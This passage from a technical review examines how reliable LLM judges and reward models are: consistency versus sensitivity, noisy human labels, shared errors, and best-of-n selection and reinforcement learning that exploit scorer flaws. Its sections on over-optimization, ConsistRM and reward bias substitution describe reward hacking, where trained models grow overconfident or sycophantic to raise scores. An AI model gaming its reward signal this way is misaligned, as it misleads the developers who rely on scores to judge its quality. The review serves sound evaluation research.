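The two steadiest judges, with an invariance of 0.979 each, were also the least sensitive, at 0.168 and 0.093. This trade-off comes partly from the method. A cut-off that ignores small movements of the grade ignores more changes of both kinds, so requiring 90 percent invariance lowers sensitivity. The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and the experiment used one criterion, so the 0.319 is not a general estimate of how much LLM judges miss. It is still good evidence that a judge can score very high on invariance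 tests and miss most of the changes that matter.

### Labels that surface features can predict

The obvious remedy is to compare scores with human labels. This works only if the labels are hard to predict without judging quality. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that had access only to surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and patterns of characters. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time:

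| Benchmark | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

Always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7 percent of the time on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues attribute this bias towards short responses to an attempt to stop reward models from scoring well by favouring long ones.

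Skywork-8B gets about 91 percent on RewardBench's original pairs, far more than these predictors do, so high benchmark accuracy can still be meaningful. The predictors also learned patterns specific to each benchmark and did much worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on one set and tested them on another. But anyone who reports 65 percent accuracy on such a benchmark should compare it with 62 percent, not 50. It is unclear whether MT-Bench's labels are flawed, because people may simply like the longer or better formatted answer.

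Agreement by chance makes some judges look better too. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84.9 percent of the human votes on MT-Bench but had a kappa of only 0.511, and they found gaps of this size for all 21 judges they tested. Chance can't explain the whole gap. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa presumably includes them, so much of the gap may reflect trouble with ties.

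A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split experts' written explanations into separate reasons and measured how many of them appeared among a judge's own reasons. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50 percent fewer of the human reasons.

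In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models picked the better response. The other response exceeded the limit and never named the product, and the larger model, o3, gave those faults as its reasons. The smaller model's reasons were the better response's emoji and its heading, which claimed to respect the limit. These matched none of the four human reasons.

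A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict, so this is indirect evidence about how o3-mini judges. The training results are more convincing. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for matching human reasons as well as verdicts, it scored 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, 7 points higher than when they rewarded only verdicts.

### Repeatable judges that disagree with people

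Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared repeatability with human ratings directly. GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019, wrote three responses to each of 100 questions. Nine people and two judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rated all 300 responses from 0 to 100, and each judge did so three times:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
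| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score minus average human rating | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more repeatable judge agreed less with people, although the difference between the correlations is well within the margin of error. Both judges did reasonably well on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678, and poorly on writing, with 0.156 and 0.132. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.026 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.506 for Qwen2.5-7B. Response length explained little of the disagreement.

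Both judges are small and old, and responses from GPT-2 are an unusual test, since many are probably bad in ways that are hard to rank. The human ratings are also surprisingly uniform for ratings of writing and reasoning, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators. The experiment shows that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still agree only weakly with human ratings, but it gives little idea of how often this happens with better judges.

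The data from Norman and colleagues include stronger models. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, chose the objectively correct response on JudgeBench 64.5 percent of the time, the lowest rate among the 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable but chose correctly 96.4 percent of the time. A high rank on one benchmark also did not guarantee a high rank on the other, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

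The largest recurring error in these studies is in Sunkavalli's essay audit, where most judges were reliable enough with a single score. On a 0 to 1000 scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The human scores came from practice-essay websites and may be too generous, but that doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the two judges. On English essays scored by two trained graders, the graders' averages differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it.

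A correlation can't reveal this kind of error, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Averaging more runs doesn't remove the error.

With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, judged against the human scores. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it. This cut the share of essays wrongly failed to 10 percent but raised the share wrongly passed from 1 to 16 percent, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

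The offset may be harmless for ranking. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for harshness changed which judges agreed best with the human scores and found no change larger than chance could produce, but the test could only have detected fairly large changes.

The offset sometimes differed between good and bad essays. On two of the four English essay sets, all eleven judges scored weak essays more generously than strong ones, relative to a human grader. On another set, the pattern was typically reversed. Because the error depends on the quality of the essay, subtracting the same amount from every score can't correct it.

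An offset can also change when a provider updates a model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. Someone who tested each version separately could find both reliable and miss the drop.

### Are more consistent judges better?

An experiment by Oesterheld, cross-posted to the forum LessWrong, suggests that consistency is still a useful, though weak, hint of quality. The motivation came from philosophy, where people often can't agree on the right answer to a question but can agree that two wordings of it deserve the same answer.

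The experiment used a dataset called LMCA, in which judges rate critiques on conceptual topics. Language models wrote 398 slight rewordings of critiques, and Oesterheld approved each one by hand. A judge then scored both versions 20 to 40 times. The aim was to estimate the squared difference between the two long-run averages, but simply squaring the difference between the sample averages gives too high a figure, because random noise always makes the two differ a little. The estimate corrects for this:

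$$\widehat{d^2}=(\bar x-\bar y)^2-\frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(X)+\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(Y)}{n}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average scores of the two versions and $n$ is the number of scores for each. If both versions have the same true average and a variance of 0.04, for instance, 20 scores each would produce an average squared difference of 0.004 from noise alone, and the second term removes it.

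Oesterheld then divided the result by the variance of the judge's scores over the whole dataset. Without this step, a judge that gave everything nearly the same score would look very consistent. Oesterheld points out that this step is flawed, because a judge can increase its variance by giving many scores of 0 and 1 without becoming more sensitive to anything relevant.

The last step was to correlate this inconsistency with the judge's error rate in ranking the critiques. A positive correlation means that more consistent judges make fewer errors:

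| Judges compared | Number | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, one outlier removed | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| Different models, outlier included | 33 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 Nano with different prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with different prompts and temperatures | 105 | 0.027 | 0.78 |

The comparison between models is the hardest to interpret. According to a comment accompanying the cross-post, consistency under rephrasing rises with general capability. That alone could produce the correlation, since a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. There were also clear exceptions, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that was among the most consistent.

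GPT-5 Nano is the better test because the underlying model stays the same. A correlation of 0.24 means consistency accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in error rates (0.24 squared). The true relationship could be stronger, since both quantities had large margins of error and such noise usually weakens a correlation. But the result for Claude Haiku 3 is compatible with no relationship, and that model's retirement cut the experiment short. Choosing the most consistent of several prompts might therefore help a little on average, but it would often pick a worse one.

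### Errors in the human labels

Many of these studies use human ratings to measure quality, but those ratings also contain errors, so the square-root bound applies to them too. According to *SCRIBE* (2026), which studies ratings of word meanings, a model that gave every item its true value would correlate with the average human rating only at the square root of that average's reliability.

For helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a single annotator at 0.62, so even a perfect scorer would correlate at about 0.79 with one annotator's ratings. For coherence, the reliability is only 0.26 and the limit is about 0.51. If a scorer correlates at 0.5 with one annotator's helpfulness ratings, its correlation with the underlying quality could be about $0.5/0.79$, or 0.63, if the annotators' errors are random.

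Some correlations remain low even after such corrections. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) had people rate how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, and with about 7.4 ratings per image the highest achievable correlation was about 0.74. The study's model reached 0.262, so noisy ratings explain less than half of its shortfall from a perfect correlation. In Tiwari's study, noise among the annotators explains almost nothing, because their average rating had a reliability of 0.996.

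Agreement figures for labels also depend on how developers select the ratings. In HelpSteer2, up to five annotators rated each response, and the developers kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Along with at least two further human reviews, this selection helped bring agreement on helpfulness to a weighted kappa of 0.706, as *HelpSteer2* reports. Discarding ratings that disagree removes careless work, but it would raise agreement even if the dissenting annotators were right.

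Some annotators are much more reliable than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability for each annotator and finds an average of 0.646 in MultiPref, another preference dataset, with most annotators between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the lowest estimates were for annotators who had labelled very few examples, so they may reflect the lack of data more than the annotators' actual reliability.

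A more basic worry is that annotators sometimes have no settled opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratings behind RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, and applies consistency checks to the annotators. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Across 683 pairs of nearly identical items, the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9 percent of pairs.

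Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Overall, 35.7 percent of the ratings for similar requests differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates the problem, because it includes pairs where one request really was more harmful. Among the pairs they considered equivalent, about 29 percent differed by more than 15 points.

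Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency.

Another possible explanation is that some consistent annotators barely vary their ratings, like a scorer that always returns 7. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will be very consistent and have a high average, so selecting annotators for consistency could favour people who make few distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered labels are better for training.

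They also acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect an annotator who reads the criterion differently from everyone else. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings that reflect a real preference, but for informativeness. This is a recurring error like $b$, but in the labels, and a reward model trained on enough of these ratings will reproduce it.

### When scorers share their errors

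If several scorers made independent errors, their agreement would be strong evidence of a response's quality, even without human labels, because little besides quality would explain it. But scorers may share errors, since developers often start from the same few language models and train on the same preference data, and they sometimes use one model's outputs to train another.

Tiwari's two judges illustrate the problem. Their scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with the human ratings. If the human ratings captured everything the two judges had in common, the expected correlation between them would be only

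$$0.275\times0.340\approx0.09$$

So most of their agreement comes from something the annotators didn't measure. It could be a real merit that all nine annotators missed, but a shared error seems more likely because the annotators agreed so closely with each other.

The misleading code comments in reWordBench give a clearer case, since the correct program is known. With these comments, Skywork-8B was right on only 22 percent of the pairs and URM on 15 percent. Both models must therefore have been wrong on at least 63 percent of the pairs, and they would have agreed with each other on all of those. Both start from Llama 3.1 8B, as their full names indicate.

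Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. Suppose each of $J$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The error variance of the panel's average score is then

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{J}\right)$$

Five judges reduce the error variance to a fifth of its original size when $r=0$, but only to three fifths when $r=0.5$. Even a hundred judges would leave slightly more than half of it when $r=0.5$.

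*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, and measures both the correlation between errors and the benefit of pooling verdicts. Its eight judges come from only two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax, so judges from more varied sources might well share fewer errors. Testing this requires labelled responses, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the judges are right.

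## Consistency under selection and training pressure

Most tests so far have used ordinary responses, such as those in a benchmark. But developers often use the reward model's score to decide which responses to keep. If a system returns the highest-scoring of 256 candidates, that response is more likely than an ordinary one to be overrated, because a response can get the highest score by being overrated.

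### Why selection finds the errors

Suppose a scorer works well on 99 percent of responses and badly overrates the other 1 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates is overrated is

$$1-0.99^n$$

If a reward model overrates 1 percent of responses, the chance that a set of independently sampled candidates includes at least one overrated response is about 15 percent for 16 candidates and 92 percent for 256. A system that selects the highest-scoring candidate returns an overrated response if an inflated score is higher than every accurate one.

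To see what this does to quality, suppose the quality of ordinary responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer ranks these responses perfectly. The overrated responses all have a quality of −1 but score above everything else. The response with the highest score then has this expected quality:

| Candidates | Chance of returning an overrated response | Expected quality |
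|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.71 |

More candidates help at first, because the best of sixteen ordinary responses is usually better than the best of four. Beyond about sixteen, selection mostly picks overrated responses, and with 256 candidates the result is worse than picking at random, even though the expected score rises throughout.

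This scorer would look excellent on ordinary responses, and its within-prompt accuracy on random pairs would be about 98 percent. Scoring the same response repeatedly can't reveal the error, because the error recurs each time. A rewording test on 100 responses would include about one overrated response, and would expose the error only if the rewording happened to remove its cause.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a good response whose score is far too low isn't chosen, and another good one usually takes its place. If half of the 1 percent were underrated rather than overrated, the chance of an overrated response among 256 candidates would fall to 72 percent. The errors could also cluster. If they all occurred on responses to just 1 percent of the prompts, the other 99 percent of prompts would be unaffected, however many candidates there were.

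Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published a widely cited study of it in 2022. Reinforcement learning can take it further than choosing among 256 candidates, because training changes what the language model writes. A kind of response the model originally produced once in a million attempts can become common if it scores well.

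### Measuring the top-scored responses

One remedy is to test the scorer on the responses it rates highest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose a metric for this called RETA, short for "reliability at $\eta$", where $\eta$ is the fraction of responses to keep. For each prompt, it compares the average quality of the top-scored fraction with the average quality of all responses:

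$$\text{RETA}(\eta)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\frac{\text{mean quality of the top fraction }\eta\text{ for }x}{\text{mean quality of all responses to }x}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of prompts. Choosing at random gives 1. The benchmark has 100 prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, with 256 responses to each from Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated every response ten times, and the average rating measures quality. The labels cost about 200 dollars, and anyone can reuse them to test another reward model.

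The table shows six of the ten reward models tested. The first column gives their accuracy on the dataset's human preference pairs, and the second their accuracy on pairs of the generated responses, as judged by GPT-4:

| Reward model | Accuracy, human pairs | Accuracy, generated pairs | RETA for the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 77.4% | 1.063 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 76.7% | 1.061 |
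| RMv2-7B | 74.7% | 71.6% | 1.054 |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 1.039 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 42.8% | 1.036 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 42.5% | 1.032 |

Selecting the top quarter by GPT-4's own ratings would give 1.184, so Starling-7B achieves about a third of the possible gain and RAFT-3B about a fifth. RAFT-3B has by far the highest accuracy on the human pairs but the second-lowest RETA of all ten models. Its developers trained it specifically for this dataset, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included some of the test data.

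Ziya-7B ranks pairs of the generated responses about as accurately as RMv2-7B, but the quarter of responses it scores highest is clearly worse. The responses and quality ratings are the same for both models, so the difference must come from where in the ranking their errors lie. Pairwise accuracy is an average over all pairs, so it gives no extra weight to errors at the top, which are the ones that matter for selection.

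Over-optimization appears as selection keeps a smaller fraction of the responses. With a reliable scorer, the average quality of the kept responses should rise, but for three of the ten models (Deberta-0.3B, Ziya-7B and RM5H-7B) it began to fall as the fraction approached zero. The best scorer can also depend on how strict the selection is. RM5H-7B, which averages five outputs of one network, did better than a similar single-output model when at least 1/32 of the responses (8 out of 256) were kept, and worse when fewer were kept. An average of three separately trained reward models stayed close to the best of the three throughout. These comparisons become noisier as the fraction shrinks because they use fewer responses.

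That noise is also why Chen and colleagues prefer a fraction of the responses to the single best one. When they plotted the quality of the second-highest-scoring response instead of the highest-scoring one, they got quite different curves for the same reward models.

RETA relies on GPT-4 for its quality ratings, so a response that both GPT-4 and the reward model overrate counts as a success. It compares responses only within a prompt, so it can't detect the offsets that distort filtering across prompts. It also tests only the best of the responses that Llama-2-7B-Chat already writes. A language model trained with reinforcement learning may come to write very different responses, and Chen and colleagues leave the relationship between RETA and the results of such training to later work.

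### Teaching a scorer to match answers to questions

If consistency goes along with quality, making a reward model more consistent might make it better to optimize against. Shen and colleagues tested this in 2023, after their reward models did no better than guessing on Contrast Instructions, a benchmark of similar-looking instructions.

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first changes the training data. For each pair of responses, a program makes five versions with some words replaced by synonyms, represents each version as a point in a plane, and picks one at the outer edge of the group to replace the original in training. The second changes the scoring by averaging a new response's score with those of almost identical training examples (cosine similarity above 0.95), giving more weight to closer matches.

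Together, the remedies raised response consistency from 53.6 to 57.3 percent and instruction consistency from 49.4 to 54.1 percent, both still far below the human figures. Ordinary accuracy on the original preference data barely changed, from 75.6 to 75.9 percent. Shen and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure consistency. It could equally mean that the remedies made the scorer a little more consistent without making it much better at judging responses.

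Shen and colleagues also trained two chatbots with reinforcement learning to see whether a reward model's consistency carries over to the chatbot. They made the more consistent reward model by training it on extra examples in the same format as Contrast Instructions, not by using either remedy. Reward models trained this way reached 64.2 and 62.9 percent on the two consistency measures, although they call this comparison unfair because the training examples resemble the test.

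Human raters then assessed the two chatbots' answers to 500 questions, with 0 for no, 50 for partly or unsure and 100 for yes:

| Reward model used in training | Relevance | Usefulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| More consistent | 92.2% | 57.8% | 50.0% |

The gain in usefulness is statistically significant. GPT-4 also gave the second chatbot higher average scores on MT-Bench: 3.89 versus 3.44 out of 10 for single questions, and 3.18 versus 2.39 for longer conversations.

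This is good evidence because people rated the chatbots' answers directly, without relying on the consistency measure. But the second reward model was also trained on extra examples, which may have helped in ways other than making it more consistent. The experiment also compares only one chatbot of each kind, so chance in training could explain part of the difference.

The lack of improvement in factuality makes sense, because a scorer can often match answers to questions by topic and key words, as the word-overlap scorer does, without factual knowledge. This kind of training could therefore make a chatbot's answers more direct without making them more accurate.

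### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench to test reward models on edited text, also trained a reward model to resist such edits. Their training data had a human rating $s$ for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the response. The loss was

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

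The first part is ordinary regression on ratings. The second part, with weight $\alpha=10$, penalises the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

Wu and colleagues compared this model with a standard one on the four parts of RewardBench, before and after the reWordBench edits:

| Part of the benchmark | Standard, original → edited | With penalty, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
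| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3% | 90.5 → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1% | 66.4 → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3% | 78.9 → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9% | 84.9 → 69.1% |

The penalty made the drop in accuracy smaller in every part, and nearly halved it for difficult chat, but it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every part. On the edited pairs, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in three parts and fell by 2 points for safety. So the model became better at judging edited text overall, but by less than the smaller drop suggests.

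Most of the improvement was on edits the model hadn't trained on. For difficult chat, the drop under paraphrase fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop under the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. For reasoning, the drop under paraphrase grew slightly. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings also helped, but less than the penalty did.

A reward model can reduce this penalty without judging any better. Giving every response the same score would eliminate it completely, although the regression part of the loss works against that. A milder version is to shrink all scores towards the average. Suppose the ratings have mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is $k(s+u)$, where $u$ is an error due to wording with a variance of 0.05, independent for the response and its paraphrase. The expected loss is then

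$$(k-1)^2+0.05k^2+10\times2\times0.05k^2=(k-1)^2+1.05k^2$$

which is smallest at $k\approx0.49$. Without the penalty, the best value is about 0.95. The penalty therefore cuts the shift in score under paraphrase roughly in half, but the ranking of the responses stays exactly the same. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, which shrinking can't improve, so this can't explain their gains. It would be a serious problem in a study that reported only how far the scores moved.

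They also tested both reward models under selection by having each pick one of 64 responses that a language model wrote to each prompt. In another test, they fine-tuned the language model on the chosen responses and compared the results. In every setting, an LLM judge preferred the answers obtained with the penalised reward model to those obtained with the standard one, choosing them in up to 59 percent of comparisons. Controlling for length didn't change the overall result.

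This is more relevant than benchmark accuracy because the reward models had to choose from many candidates. However, the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases. The penalised model had learned to treat Llama's phrasing as equivalent to the original, which might be part of the reason its choices suited the judge. Human raters would have been a better check, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation might add further insights.

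### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

ConsistRM uses consistency as the training signal. Liang and colleagues train a generative reward model that reads two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. For each pair, the model produces eight verdicts, coded −1 for the first response and 1 for the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. The reward is 1 for a verdict that matches this label and −1 for one that doesn't.

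For example, suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response and three favour the second, for an average of −0.25. If the earlier labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.25, and the second response counts as the correct answer for this round. Training then penalises the five majority verdicts. The earlier labels stop a temporary swing in the model's verdicts from reinforcing itself.

A critique also receives a bonus of 0.1 if it closely resembles the model's other critiques of the same pair and its verdict matches the label.

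A judge could earn all of these rewards without reading the responses. If it always chose the first response and wrote the same critique, its verdicts would agree perfectly. It could also make the same error on a pair every time, and training would then make it more confident in that error.

Liang and colleagues therefore used five benchmarks with labelled pairs as an outside check. The average accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 70.9 to 73.5 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for similar training on human labels. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 68.6 to 71.0 percent, compared with 69.8 percent with human labels. The JudgeBench accuracies are position-consistent, but accuracy also rose on the other benchmarks, so the improvement isn't limited to order consistency.

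Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training examples, though not to compute the rewards. Before training, they removed every pair for which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. Someone without labels couldn't repeat the procedure exactly, and it's unclear how well the method would work without this step.

The kind of consistency rewarded made a large difference across the variants tested. Without the labels from earlier rounds, training rewarded only agreement among the current verdicts and similarity among critiques, and Qwen3-8B averaged 70.4 percent, slightly below the untrained model.

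Another variant replaced the similarity bonus with a bonus for high-confidence critiques, with confidence measured by token probabilities. Qwen3-4B's average on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to about 65.4 percent, below the 66.7 percent it reached when trained with no critique bonus. Liang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, with the model becoming more confident in wrong answers.

### Removing one flaw and strengthening another

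Even if a remedy removes the flaw it targets, optimization may exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with length. Reward models often favour long responses, so a common remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated each setting four times. The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence in its answers. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and stayed the same on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

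A simple model shows how this can happen even though the reward for confidence never changes. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence. Suppose also that the two have a correlation of −0.5 in the language model's original responses, because longer answers contain more caveats. If both follow normal distributions and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 1, the best policy shifts the average of each feature by

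$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}g_{\text{length}}\\g_{\text{confidence}}\end{pmatrix}$$

where the $g$ values are the points per standard deviation.

| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for both | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reward for length removed | −0.25 | +0.50 |

The reward for length had been holding confidence down, because longer answers tended to be more cautious. Removing it doubles the shift in confidence. A test of the corrected reward model on the original responses would show no reward for length and the same reward for confidence as before, which is exactly what the developer wanted.

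The result in the actual experiment may have a more direct cause. Phrases like "I'm not certain, but" use up tokens, so a penalty on tokens discourages them. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that helps the model answer correctly. Either way, a developer who checked only response length would consider the remedy a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result about such tests. An attempt to remove a bias can succeed, shift the pressure to another flaw, or go too far and lower quality without such a shift. All three outcomes can give identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even if the true quality of every response in that set is known. This is because training leads the language model to write different responses, and two reward models that agree on the whole test set can differ on the new ones. Enlarging the test set doesn't solve this if its responses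 still don't come from the optimized language model.

They prove that one can distinguish the outcomes by examining the optimized responses and measuring other features as well as the targeted one. They recommend starting from at least two language models, applying best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) along with correctness. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with the evidence needed to establish success. Their approach would still miss a shift towards a flaw that isn't among the measured features.

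The same concern applies to remedies for inconsistency. A reward model that no longer reacts to typos or quotation marks may still overrate confident errors, and a language model trained against it can exploit that tendency. Wu and colleagues' test on selected answers covers some of this risk, but an LLM judge's overall preference doesn't show which features of the answers changed.

### From a better filter to a better language model

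It is also uncertain how much a better score improves a language model trained on the selected data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's average score led to worse selections on HelpSteer. To test whether such a difference carries over to training, they filtered a pool of training data both ways, kept 30 percent each time, and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each selection.

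The two selections had a Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either selection) of 0.30. For selections of equal size, this means they shared about 46 percent of their items. The two fine-tuned models still performed almost identically. Each won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons against the original model, and the judges rated the model trained on raw scores and the one trained on centred scores about even when comparing them directly. This held both for full fine-tuning and for a method that updates only a small number of parameters.

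Neither model clearly improved on the original, so the results don't show whether the choice of filter affects the benefit of training. Each selection provided only 2,449 training pairs, which may be too few.

The judges were also unreliable. In the experiment with the cheaper method, one judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 22 to 27 percent of the prompts, and the other for 8 to 12 percent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore say that the comparison does not show whether the filters differ or are equivalent. Without the order swap, readers could easily have taken the results near 50 percent as evidence that the two models were equally good.
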